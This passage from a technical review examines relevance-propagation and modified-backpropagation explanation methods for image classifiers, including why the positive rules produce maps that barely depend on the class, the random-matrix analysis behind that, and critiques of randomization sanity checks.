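and for inputs that fell, $m^+$ and $m^-$ trade places. If the two multipliers are equal, the sum is just $W_l^T m_l$. This mixing of positive and negative relevance is why, according to Sixt and colleagues, DeepLIFT doesn't converge. It was the only modified method to pass all their tests.

To check the explanation, they removed the mixing, so that positive relevance used only positive weights and negative relevance only negative ones:

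$$m_{l-1}^+ = (W_l^+)^T m_l^+ , \qquad m_{l-1}^- = (W_l^-)^T m_l^- .$$

The positive half is now a chain of nonnegative matrices, as in the z+ rule. The negative half is too if we group its layers in pairs, because the product of two nonpositive matrices is nonnegative. Both halves should therefore approach rank one. In the experiments, the altered method converged about as fast as the z+ rule, though numerical instabilities drove the cosine similarity to zero in the first layers of ResNet-50.

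The two-pixel network shows what the separation loses. With a zero reference, every change is positive. For class 2, full DeepLIFT gives the hidden neurons multipliers of −1 and 1. The first pixel has a weight of 1 on both neurons, so its two terms cancel, and the map is (0, 2). The positive chain of the altered method gives them multipliers of 0 and 1, and the map becomes (2, 1). If the second row of $W_2$ changes to (1, 1), full DeepLIFT returns (4, 0), while the altered method returns (4, 1). Under the altered method, the first pixel's share rises only from 67% to 80%, and it can't fall below 67% for any $W_2$, the same floor as under the z+ rule. The altered method and the z+ rule both lose the negative weight that lets one hidden neuron cancel another.

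### Noise and division by small values

Signed rules produce noisier maps, and researchers disagree about the cause. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) attributes the noise to division by small numbers. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator of the basic rule is close to zero, and the relevance shares become very large.

By the derivation above, this shouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, because a neuron's relevance contains the same small activation, which cancels. But Nyiri and Gibaru leave the bias out of the denominator. Suppose a neuron has contributions 5 and −4.99 and a bias of 1, so its activation is 1.01. If its relevance is also 1.01, their formula divides by 0.01 and passes on 505 and −504. With the bias counted as an input, the shares are 5, −4.99 and 1. Part of the problem they describe therefore comes from how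 the rule handles biases. The noise of gradient × input remains even when the division causes no problems.

Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator is the usual repair. On ResNet-50, this still caused numerical overflow in their tests, and the value of $\varepsilon$ above 1 that prevented it gave poor maps. Their own rule drops the division by the sum of contributions and divides by the number of inputs instead. For a dense layer with $N$ inputs,

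$$r_{l-1,i} = \frac{1}{N}\, h_{l-1,i} \sum_j (W_l)_{ji}\, r_{l,j} .$$

Chaining the dense layers gives, up to a constant factor,

$$r_0 \propto x \odot \big( W_1^T\, \mathrm{diag}(h_1)\, W_2^T\, \mathrm{diag}(h_2) \cdots W_n^T v_k \big) .$$

This rule is gradient × input with each on-off mask replaced by the activations, so paths through strongly active neurons get more weight. The rule keeps the signs of the weights, and the map still depends on the class. In the two-pixel network, the first pixel's share is 50% before the change to $W_2$ and 80% after it. Gradient × input gives the correct values for this network, 0% and 100%, so removing the division makes the result somewhat less accurate here.

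Nyiri and Gibaru say their rule conserves relevance up to a factor. This is a weak property, since any map with a nonzero total has it. In the two-pixel network, the factor is 2 before the change and 2.5 after it. Residual connections still need a division by a sum to bring the two branches to a common scale.

They tested the rule by keeping only an image's most relevant inputs, blacking out the rest and checking whether the network still recognized it. On photographs of cats and dogs, with a classifier built on VGG-16's convolutional layers, accuracy was 81% when 15% of the inputs remained, compared with 62% for the best competing LRP rule. On ImageNet-style pictures, accuracy with the $\varepsilon$ rule was only about 2.5% when a quarter of the pixels remained. One competing rule, which gave equal weight to the shares of positive and negative contributions, produces no negative entries,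 so comparing against it doesn't test signed rules. Like the patch-blurring test in their 2026 paper, this test can give a high score to a map that marks the whole animal for every class.

### Do gradients never converge?

Sixt and colleagues state that the gradient doesn't converge to a rank-one matrix, so methods that rely on it avoid the problem. They don't prove this, and it is false for infinitely deep random networks. If we multiply many square matrices with independent Gaussian entries of either sign, the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest grows exponentially with the number of matrices, so the product tends to rank one.

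The speed depends on the width. Mathematicians describe it with Lyapunov exponents, which give the average growth per matrix of the logarithm of each singular value. For $n \times n$ matrices with standard Gaussian entries, Ipsen (2014), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of rectangular real, complex and quaternionic Ginibre matrices*, gives the exponents as

$$\mu_k = \tfrac12 \log 2 + \tfrac12\, \psi(k/2), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n,$$

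where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The gap between the two largest exponents is $\tfrac12[\psi(n/2) - \psi((n-1)/2)]$. To simplify it, we can use the expansion $\psi(z) \approx \log z - 1/(2z)$, which *On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices* (2013) also quotes. The gap is then

$$\mu_n - \mu_{n-1} \approx \frac{1}{2n} .$$

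For 2 × 2 matrices, the exact gap is $\log 2$, so the ratio of the two singular values doubles with every matrix and reaches about a thousand after ten. At $n = 512$, the gap is 0.00098, so sixteen layers raise the ratio by only 1.6%, and doubling it takes about 700 layers.

These exponents describe very deep products, and at 16 layers random variation is larger than the gap between the top two. By Ipsen's formula, the top exponent estimated from 16 matrices varies by about 0.008 from one random product to the next, eight times the gap. The fluctuations would shrink to the size of the gap at about a thousand layers. Hanin and Paouris (2020) prove in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* that the squared singular values of a product of finitely many matrices, suitably rescaled, spread out evenly between 0 and 1. This fits the gap above, because with $n$ values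 spread evenly up to 1, the top two squares differ by about $1/n$, and the logarithms of the singular values themselves differ by about $1/(2n)$.

Multiplying two unrelated backward signals by the same Gaussian matrix of width $n$ changes the cosine between them by a random amount of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The changes are as likely to be negative as positive, so after $t$ layers the cosine is typically around $\sqrt{t/n}$, which is 0.18 for 16 layers of width 512. Under nonnegative Gaussian matrices with half their entries zeroed, the cosine was 0.99996 after three layers.

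ReLU masks speed up the convergence a little. If half of 512 neurons are active, the effective width is 256, the gap doubles to about 0.002, and the typical cosine after 16 layers rises to 0.25. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) places random diagonal matrices of zeros and ones between the factors of a matrix product, much like the masks in a gradient, and notes that the regime where depth and width grow together remains poorly understood.

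Real networks also have layers of different widths. In Ipsen's formula for rectangular matrices, each layer contributes its own gap, so narrow layers contribute most. If we use VGG-16's channel counts as widths, the hidden layers together raise the ratio by about 4%, or 7% if half the neurons are inactive. This is small compared with the collapse under a positive rule.

Trained weights aren't Gaussian, so none of this proves that a trained network's gradients still depend on the class. *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015) reviews extensions to isotropic matrices, whose distribution is the same in every direction, but training makes some directions more prominent than others. Sixt and colleagues measured singular values in VGG-16 that suggest its layers don't reinforce a common direction, and they found no convergence for gradient × input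 on any of their networks. A much narrower and deeper network could behave differently. With ten neurons per layer and a hundred layers, the Gaussian formula gives a largest singular value about 350 times the second, so even the plain gradient would give almost the same map for every class.

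## Corrections applied only to the top layers

Signed rules keep the class but give noisy maps, while positive rules give clean maps and lose the class. Several groups have tried to get both by putting a signed step near the output, where the classes differ, and a positive rule in the layers below. If the positive rule takes over at layer $m$, the map is

$$r_0 = P\, r_m , \qquad P = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_m .$$

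The signed step determines $r_m$, and $P$ is the same for every class. The map can therefore depend on the class only to the extent that $P$ preserves differences in $r_m$.

### What a positive lower half lets through

Suppose that layer $m$ is convolutional and that $P$ has converged locally, so that all channels at one position $p$ send their relevance to the pixels in the same pattern $c_p$, whose entries sum to one. Then

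$$r_0 \approx \sum_p \rho_p\, c_p ,$$

where $\rho_p$ is the total relevance at position $p$, summed over its channels. The class determines the numbers $\rho_p$. It can make a region strong, faint or negative, but it has no influence on the pattern $c_p$ inside the region. If $m$ is VGG-16's last convolutional layer, only 196 totals, one for each position, would matter out of the 100,352 numbers in $r_m$.

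The earlier example shows this with signed relevance. It has two positions with two channels each, and every layer applies the matrix $Z$ with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) at both positions. Both classes have a logit of 4.

| | Left position | Right position |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, start | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Class A, after ten layers | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Class B, start | (−2, 1) | (4, 1) |
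| Class B, after ten layers | (−0.6, −0.4) | (3.0, 2.0) |

Each position keeps its total, but its channels always end up in the ratio 60 to 40. Class A's negative relevance has disappeared because there was more positive relevance at the same position. If a position started with (1, −1), no relevance would be left there. In such a map, a place with strong evidence both for and against the class looks the same as a place with no evidence.

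### Composite LRP

Composite LRP applies the basic rule to the dense layers at the top and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutions, usually with $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 2$. Near the input it often uses the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs. Composite LRP had spread with little testing before Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) evaluated it in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*.

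They measured the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box and divided it by the share of the image that the box covers, so a uniform map scores 1. They used about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, many of which show several kinds of object, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one label each. To check that the networks rely on the objects, they painted over either the object or its surroundings, and painting over the object lowered the logit more.

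| Rule | PASCAL VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule in all layers | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Alpha-beta rule in all layers, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |

The gain is large on PASCAL VOC, where a map has to separate one object from another, and small on ImageNet, where marking the only object is enough. The networks also differ, so the images may not explain all of the contrast. Without the correction for box size, the composite rule with $\alpha = 1$ placed 69.0% of its positive relevance inside the boxes on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for the alpha-beta rule alone and 71.0% for guided backpropagation. The claim that composite LRP clearly beats the other methods on both datasets therefore depends on that correction. Sixt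 and colleagues suggest that one reason few people had noticed the class-insensitivity of modified backpropagation is that standard datasets have few images with several classes.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues also computed relevance maps for both classes on one photograph of a cat and a dog. The composite maps separated the animals, even when the researchers applied the flat rule to all of VGG-16's convolutional layers. That rule uses neither the weights nor the activations of those layers, so in this photograph the relevance leaving the dense layers must already have contained the information that separated the cat from the dog.

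### Randomizing the weights under composite LRP

Sixt and colleagues ran their randomization test on composite LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but the structure of the underlying image stayed and only its local strength seemed to differ, as the formula with $\rho_p$ and $c_p$ predicts. Using CSC, they traced this to the alpha-beta rule. Two random relevance vectors stayed apart through the dense layers and began to align once the rule was applied.

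This improvement is limited. A reader may correctly identify from such a map which animal the network responded to, but the fur, whiskers and outlines in the map would look the same for any class at that location. Sixt and colleagues also point out that modified rules tend to highlight contours, although Geirhos and others had found that convolutional networks respond more to texture than to shape. For example, a network wrongly classifies a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. The sharp outlines in a map can therefore suggest a wrong reason for the network's decision.

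Composite LRP did not prevent the global convergence on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues give two reasons. First, the global average pooling layer below the network's single dense layer replaces each channel by its average over the 7 × 7 positions, so in the backward pass it gives every position the same gradient vector. Second, the 3 × 3 filters overlap on such small maps.

The pooling layer can't be the whole reason, because the basic rule multiplies the gradient by the activations. Write $h_{pq}$ for the activation of channel $q$ at position $p$ and $w_{kq}$ for the weight of that channel for class $k$. If we leave out the bias, the relevance at position $p$ adds up to

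$$\rho_p = \frac{1}{49} \sum_q w_{kq}\, h_{pq} .$$

This is a class activation map, a coarse method for locating a class in networks that end with average pooling. Its values can differ between positions and between classes, so in ResNet-50 the composite rule starts with usable information about location. The positive layers below then blur it. ResNet-50 has fewer signed layers than VGG-16 and more positive ones. The amount of blurring in a given photograph depends on the activations and on how much relevance passes through the residual connections, which keep it at the same position.

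### Subtracting a second map

Contrastive methods keep the positive rule and subtract what the classes have in common. The idea comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), who introduced excitation backpropagation in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. For each class, such as "elephant", they construct a virtual "non-elephant" output with the same weights multiplied by −1. Let $N_n$ be the z+ matrix of the last layer computed from $-W_n$. Contrastive excitation backpropagation then starts with

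$$r_{n-1} = (Z_n - N_n)\, v_k$$

and applies the z+ rule to all the layers below. At the end, it sets negative values to zero. Since the z+ rule is linear, one backward pass gives the difference between the two maps.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) brought the idea to LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. Their map is

$$r_0 = \big[\, R - R_{\text{dual}} \,\big]^+ ,$$

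where $R$ is the ordinary z+ map and $R_{\text{dual}}$ is a map for the opposite concept. In one version, the opposite concept consists of all other classes, and each of them starts with an equal share of the explained class's logit. In the other version, it is Zhang and colleagues' negated output. By linearity, that version equals contrastive excitation backpropagation multiplied by the logit and carried down to the pixels.

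Both starting vectors have the same total, so their difference sums to zero. If the matrix product for the layers below were exactly rank one, with every column equal to $c$, multiplying it by this difference would give zero, and the map would be blank. In a finite network a small remainder is left, and normalization enlarges it for display. Sixt and colleagues say that the contrastive LRP map looks much like the tiny difference they had found between the z+ maps for a cat and a spaniel. They conclude that subtraction doesn't resolve the underlying convergence, and add that contrastive excitation backpropagation would become class-insensitive everywhere again with more dense layers.

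The remainder can still be informative because some differences shrink more slowly than others. In the other two-position example, class A starts with 70% of its relevance on the left and class B with 20%. After many layers, the difference between their maps is (0.30, 0.20) on the left and (−0.30, −0.20) on the right. Clipping removes the right side and leaves class A with the left region, where the ratio is still the usual 60 to 40. So the contrast can recover location, because differences in location shrink slowly, but not detail specific to a class.

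Subtraction can also go wrong in the top layers. The table shows the first pixel's share of the class 2 map in the two-pixel network for three versions of the second row of $W_2$. Gradient × input gives the correct share.

| Second row of $W_2$ | Gradient × input | z+ rule | Composite (basic rule on top) | Contrastive (negated output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| (−0.1, 1) | 62% | 67% | 66% | 0% |
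| (1, 1) | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the top row, the contrast is exactly right. In the middle row, the negative weight is only a tenth as large, yet the contrastive map doesn't change, because $N_n$ scales the evidence against the class to the same total as the evidence for it, however weak it is. The bottom row has no negative weight, so there is nothing to subtract. The composite rule uses the actual size of the negative weight, but the positive rule in the first layer limits how much that helps.

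Gu and colleagues blamed LRP's insensitivity on the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which let the same neurons receive relevance whatever the class. Sixt and colleagues reject this because gradient × input goes through the same masks and switches, yet its values depend on the class. The masks limit where relevance can go, but two classes can still distribute it in different proportions. Gu and colleagues ruled out another possible cause, the error of the first-order approximation in Deep Taylor Decomposition. Under the derivation's assumptions, including all the higher-order terms gives the same rules.

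### What the corrections gained

Zhang and colleagues tested their maps with the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point lies within 15 pixels of an object of the class it explains. The table shows the accuracy in percent for difficult images, where objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. COCO is another collection of photographs with many objects.

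| Map | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, GoogLeNet | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 42.6 | 42.6 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 56.8 | 61.4 | 30.7 | 36.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 55.1 | 60.4 | 32.5 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive version | 66.8 | 72.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 |

The contrast adds 11 to 12 percentage points in every column. This is solid evidence that the remainder contains information about the class, since a map that ignored the class could not reliably point to the right object among several. Subtracting the map for the negated output also improved the deconvnet, from 49.4% to 67.7% on the difficult VOC images with GoogLeNet. Its maps look almost the same for every class, but the small differences between them evidently contain information about where the objects are.

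The subtraction works only if the two maps are on the same scale. Without the z+ rule's normalization, the column sums are no longer equal, and the part that the two maps share does not cancel. When Zhang and colleagues removed the normalization, the accuracy of the contrastive version fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, below the accuracy of always pointing at the centre. Computing the two unnormalized maps separately and scaling them before the subtraction raised the contrastive version's accuracy to 58.1%.

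None of these scores required fine detail. Zhang and colleagues took the maps from intermediate layers, which they chose for each network on separate images, and enlarged them to the size of the photograph. In GoogLeNet, accuracy varied little between layers 56, 14 and 7 positions wide, and dropped only slightly at the narrowest. We should expect this if the class-dependent part of the map is a coarse pattern that exists near the top and gains nothing from being propagated further down.

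A coarse pattern is enough to find the right object in a crowded scene, but it is less suitable for outlining the object. When Zhang and colleagues drew bounding boxes around the dominant objects in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version got 57.0% wrong and the plain version 38.7%. The contrastive version's subtraction leaves the most distinctive part of an object, while the plain map covers the whole object.

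Gu and colleagues ran a similar pointing test on the ImageNet validation images, and both of their versions did much better than ordinary LRP. They also covered the highest point of each map with a 9 × 9 patch of average pixel values and measured how much the class's activation fell.

| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
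| Contrastive LRP, negated output | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On VGG-16, the contrast improved LRP by only 4 to 5%, and guided backpropagation performed best even though its maps hardly depend on the class. Covering a single point in a photograph with one main object doesn't test whether a map is specific to its class, so I'd give this table much less weight than the pointing game on crowded scenes.

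Gu and colleagues also applied the negated-output version to eight neurons of VGG-16's first dense layer, using a photograph of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave almost the same map for all eight, while the contrastive maps picked out different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Covering the patch marked by a neuron's map usually reduced that neuron's activation more than the others'. They concede that the maps for similar classes remain similar. The formula with $\rho_p$ gives one reason, since two breeds of dog occupy the same region of the picture and differ only in detail, which the positive layers don't pass on.

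### Rules for ResNets and transformers

Both kinds of correction are still in use. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, describes the composite rule as a suggested best practice. *EVO-LRP* (2025) subtracts a map for all classes from the maps for a single class to remove the background they share, then cuts off the most extreme 1% of values at each end.

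By contrast, the method that Otsuki and colleagues proposed for ResNets in 2024 uses the z+ rule in every convolutional, pooling and dense layer, including the last one. Its split at the residual connections is also nonnegative, so it has less protection against convergence than composite LRP.

Residual connections slow the convergence. Suppose half of the relevance passes through the connection unchanged at each block, and the other half passes through three convolutions that each act like $Z$. A difference between two classes then shrinks to $(1 + 0.5^3)/2 \approx 0.56$ of its size per block, compared with 0.125 without the connections. After ResNet-50's 16 blocks, about 1/10,000 of the difference remains, which is far more than without the connections but still too little to see.

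Otsuki and colleagues evaluated their maps with insertion and deletion scores, which track the class's predicted probability as the most relevant pixels are added to a blank image or removed from the photograph. The difference between the two scores was 54.5% on ImageNet, against 37.1% for Grad-CAM, a coarse method based on the last convolutional layer. Much of the lead comes from a final step that rounds the map to eight levels, which raised the score from 37.6% to 51.0% in a separate comparison. Like the other tests that remove or blur pixels, these scores can't replace a measurement of convergence, because each map explains only one class.

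Otsuki and colleagues suggest extending their rule to transformers, but the analysis of positive chains gives a reason for caution. If a backward rule treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, attention becomes an ordinary linear layer. The basic rule then keeps the signs of the values that attention combines, so the rank-one theorem doesn't apply. A purely positive rule would instead give a chain of nonnegative matrices, as attention rollout does. Attention can also connect every part of the image with every other in a single layer, which a 3 × 3 convolution can't. The coarse differences in location that survive in VGG-16 could therefore fade much sooner in a transformer, depending on how much relevance the residual connections keep at its original position.

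## Alignment with the input and preserved activations as explanations

The rank-one theorem covers the z+ rule but not guided backpropagation, which clips its signal at every ReLU and so can't be written as a product of fixed matrices. Two later accounts are based on the network's activations instead. Zheng, Sang and Xu argue that both families of modified rules bring the backward signal closer to each layer's activations, and eventually to the image itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that top-down randomization leaves the lower layers' activations unchanged, so even a good map should stay partly the same.

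### The negative filtering rule

Zheng and colleagues take the gradient's rule, $r_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l r_l$, and delete some of its terms by setting entries of the signal or of the weight matrix to zero. They call this a filtering rule. The filter is negative if it raises the inner product between the new signal and the activations below, $h_{l-1}^T r_{l-1}$, whenever it deletes anything. For the gradient, this inner product is simple, because $M_l W_l h_{l-1} = h_l$:

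$$h_{l-1}^T W_l^T M_l\, r_l = h_l^T r_l = \sum_j h_{l,j}\, r_{l,j} .$$

Guided backpropagation deletes the terms with negative $r_{l,j}$. Activations are never negative, so the sum can only rise, and guided backpropagation qualifies.

RectGrad filters by the product of signal and activation:

$$r_{l-1} = W_l^T \big( r_l \odot \mathbb{1}[\,h_l \odot r_l > \tau\,] \big) .$$

With $\tau = 0$, RectGrad is exactly guided backpropagation. Kim and colleagues wanted a positive threshold so that irrelevant features would drop out at every layer, and Zheng and colleagues set it at 90%, which leaves about a tenth of the neurons. But a positive threshold also removes positive terms. If the products are 3, 1 and −0.5, a threshold of 2 lowers the sum from 3.5 to 3. The claim that RectGrad is always a negative filter is therefore too strong. It is one on average in a random network, where the products start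 out balanced around zero, but not once the signal aligns with the activations and every product is positive.

RectGrad also has a last step, which multiplies the signal by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) finds that this multiplication biases the maps, because a pixel with a value near zero can't score highly, however much it matters to the network. The paper illustrates this with photographs of great grey owls and proposes dropping the step, which isn't needed for the denoising.

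The z+ rule filters weights instead of signals. Dividing its relevance by the activations gives the factor $c_l$, which satisfies $c_{l-1} = (W_l^+)^T S_l\, c_l$, where $S_l$ contains each neuron's activation divided by the sum of its positive contributions. Zheng and colleagues leave out $S_l$, arguing that software rescales the finished map anyway. Without $S_l$, the rule is a negative filter, because it deletes only negative weights and $c_l$ has no negative entries when the logit is positive.

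But rescaling the finished map can't replace $S_l$, which has a separate value for each neuron. In the two-pixel network with $(1, 1)$ as the second row of $W_2$, the first pixel's share is 75% under the z+ rule and 80% if we leave out $S_l$. With $S_l$, the z+ rule conserves relevance, so the inner product $h_l^T c_l$ stays the same from layer to layer, as it does for the gradient.

The filter does change the angle with the image. For class 2 in the original two-pixel network, the gradient is (0, 2) and the z+ factor is (2/3, 2/3). Both have an inner product of 2 with the image (2, 1), but their cosine similarities with it are 0.45 and 0.95. The z+ factor is shorter, so a larger share of its length lies along the image. Zheng and colleagues measure alignment by this cosine in their experiments, and their definition would fit the z+ rule better if it also used the cosine.

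### From random weights back to the image

Their first theorem extends Nie and colleagues' result for guided backpropagation with Gaussian weights. They claim that any negative filtering rule returns approximately the input after normalization if the network has one hidden layer, enough filters, and weights that point in every direction equally often.

For guided backpropagation this is right, since the average of the active filters lies along the patch. The z+ rule destroys the symmetry that the argument needs, because it deletes individual weights according to their sign. If we average its filtered weights over the active filters, entry $i$ comes out proportional to

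$$1 + \frac{y_i}{\|y\|} ,$$

where $y$ is the patch. This is a uniform grey plus a copy of the patch. For a patch of 27 numbers the grey part has length $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$ and the patch part has length 1. Rescaling a map to the range from 0 to 1 removes a uniform grey, so the picture can still resemble the photograph, and the final multiplication by the pixels adds a further copy of it. The theorem's statement that the normalized map equals the normalized input doesn't hold for this rule, however. The unified account is on firmer ground for guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which delete signals, than for the z+ rule.

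### How alignment builds up from layer to layer

The second theorem deals with depth. After the first backward step, the signal depends on the activations, so the first theorem's independence assumption no longer holds. Zheng and colleagues show that this dependence helps the map align with the input. They compare two signals at the hidden layer, one pointing along the activations and one with independent random entries. If the neurons' weight vectors are all perpendicular to each other and equally long, the first signal gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as the second does, and the alignment is equal only if all activations are equal.

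The conditions make the proof short. Let $t$ be the signal that gets through the ReLU, $\kappa$ its cosine similarity with the activations $h$, and $\ell$ the common length of the weight vectors. Since these are perpendicular, $W^T t$ has length $\ell\,\|t\|$, and its inner product with $x$ is $h^T t$. The alignment of the map is therefore

$$\frac{h^T t}{\ell\,\|t\|\,\|x\|} = \kappa\, \frac{\|h\|}{\ell\,\|x\|} ,$$

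which is largest when $\kappa = 1$.

The two theorems can't both apply exactly to the same layer. The first needs many more filters than there are numbers in a patch, and the second needs the filters to be perpendicular to each other. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters of 27 weights each, but at most 27 vectors of that length can be perpendicular to each other. Zheng and colleagues reply that random vectors come close to meeting both conditions as their dimension grows. This describes the higher layers fairly well, since each filter there has hundreds or thousands of weights.

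For Gaussian weights we can do without perpendicularity. Take a dense layer without biases that has $d$ inputs and $N$ neurons. The part of each weight vector at right angles to the layer's input affects no activation for this image, so nothing in the signal from above depends on it. It adds noise of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, while the parts along the input add up to a length proportional to $\kappa\sqrt{N/2}$. The alignment below the layer is then

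$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\kappa^2 + 2d/N}} .$$

This formula captures the valid parts of both theorems. Its value tends to 1 for any positive $\kappa$ as the number of neurons grows, and it increases with $\kappa$. For the plain gradient in a random network, $\kappa$ is about zero, so there is no alignment however wide the layer is.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows how guided backpropagation behaves in a random network with equally wide layers. The table gives the similarities just after each backward ReLU, counted from the top.

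| Backward ReLUs passed | Signal and activations ($\kappa$) | Signals for two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The alignment with the activations soon stops at about 0.72, but the two classes keep converging, and each further layer roughly halves their remaining difference. Clipping alone would take about fifty layers to bring them to 0.99. The component along the activations, which every class shares, reduces that to about eight layers. This fills much of the gap in explaining why Sixt and colleagues measured a convergence of at least 0.99 for guided backpropagation on VGG-16. Convolutional layers with equal numbers of channels should behave much the same, because each neuron collects signals from nine overlapping patches, which offsets each patch having nine times as many numbers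 as the layer has filters. Trained weights are not Gaussian, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how fast the classes converge in a trained network.

### Tests on VGG-16

Zheng and colleagues tested how alignment with the input builds up across layers, using a method they call cascade substitution. They start with the plain gradient, replace its rule with a modified one at the top layer, then at the top two layers, and so on, each time measuring the cosine between the result and the image. On ImageNet validation images, alignment rose with the number of replaced layers for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule, in both a randomly initialized and a pretrained VGG-16.

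The formula gives the same trend. In a random network with five equally wide hidden layers, the alignment of the map is zero for the gradient and 0.23 with guided backpropagation at the top layer only. It rises to 0.29, 0.33, 0.38 and 0.45 as the other four layers are added one by one. Replacing the backward signal with the layer's own activations, which makes $\kappa$ equal to 1, beat all three modified rules throughout. The formula is again consistent with this, giving a value of 0.58.

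Alignment was much weaker in the pretrained network than in the random one. The weight vectors of different neurons in the pretrained network were more similar and varied more in length, so the conditions of the second theorem hold less well. The pretrained maps kept the edges of the object, such as a bird, but lost leaves and branches.

Feeding a layer's activations directly into the backward pass at that layer helped to locate these losses, because anything missing from the resulting picture must have disappeared below that layer. Even these pictures lacked colour, but they still showed the branches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the lower layers remove colour and the higher layers remove background. This agrees with the partial-loading experiment of Nie and colleagues, in which more of the background vanished as they loaded trained weights further up the network.

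Zheng and colleagues also varied the distribution of the random weights. Besides Gaussian weights, they tested a ring distribution, which isn't Gaussian but still favours no direction, and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which do favour some directions. The ring weights gave about the same alignment as the Gaussian ones. The uniform weights did significantly worse under all three rules and distorted the colours. They present this as evidence for their condition over the Gaussian one.

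The ring result supports them, although Nie and colleagues assumed Gaussian weights to prove their theorem and never claimed that other distributions would fail. The theory explains the uniform result less well. Favoured directions matter in two dimensions, where the average active filter for a patch at 22.5° would point to about 16°. But with 27 weights per filter, each response is a sum of many independent terms and is nearly Gaussian, so the average active filter is only about one degree off for a typical patch. Uniform weights should therefore align nearly as well as Gaussian ones, and the large gap probably has another cause.

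### Large activations survive randomization

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two ways of grading maps. Guided backpropagation does badly under top-down randomization compared with the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image. Under occlusion, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do substantially better than those three methods. Five of the paper's six authors had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but readers can check their argument step by step.

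Part of the conflict comes from how the randomization test scores a map. SSIM contains the covariance between the two maps in each window. For fixed means and variances, and covariances that aren't negative, it is smallest when the covariance is zero, where it is at most

$$\frac{\kappa_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \kappa_2} .$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual $\kappa_2$ is 0.0009, so two unrelated noise maps with a variance of 0.05 score below 0.01. This is why fresh noise easily passes the test. Rank correlation has the same defect, and so does the squared distance between maps scaled to equal strength, which is 2 for unrelated maps with zero mean. Binder and colleagues measured values close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients, and took this as a possible sign of noise.

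A network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part below the randomized layers. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map gives that pixel no relevance before or after randomization. In an experiment illustrating this, VGG-16 was kept up to layer 12, everything above was randomized with five seeds, and LRP maps were computed for three photographs. The outline of a fish, the contours of a hand and a golf ball stayed prominent, while the surface of a lake and a lawn stayed blank. A map of the summed activations at layer 12, which doesn't depend on any class, showed much the same pattern.

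Their main theorem extends this from blank areas to weak ones. Take a neuron with random Gaussian weights and two groups of inputs, where every activation in the large group $X_L$ is at least $K$ times every activation in the small group $X_S$. Each group's summed contribution is Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is proportional to the sum of its squared activations. The ratio of two such sums follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Given that the large group's sum is positive, the probability that the small group's sum exceeds it is at most

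$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}} \right) .$$

The paper states this as the exact probability, but the proof gives an upper bound. If there are five times as many small activations as large ones, and the small ones are at most a tenth the size, the bound is 7%. If they are at most a third the size, it is 20%. The probability that the small activations have the larger sum in absolute value is at most twice the bound.

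To see whether real activations are this uneven, Binder and colleagues collected them layer by layer in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 for 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the top 5%, 10% or 15% of a layer's activations with groups ranging from the bottom 10% to the bottom half, and the bound was low. One reason is that in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations are zero, and a zero contributes nothing whatever its weight.

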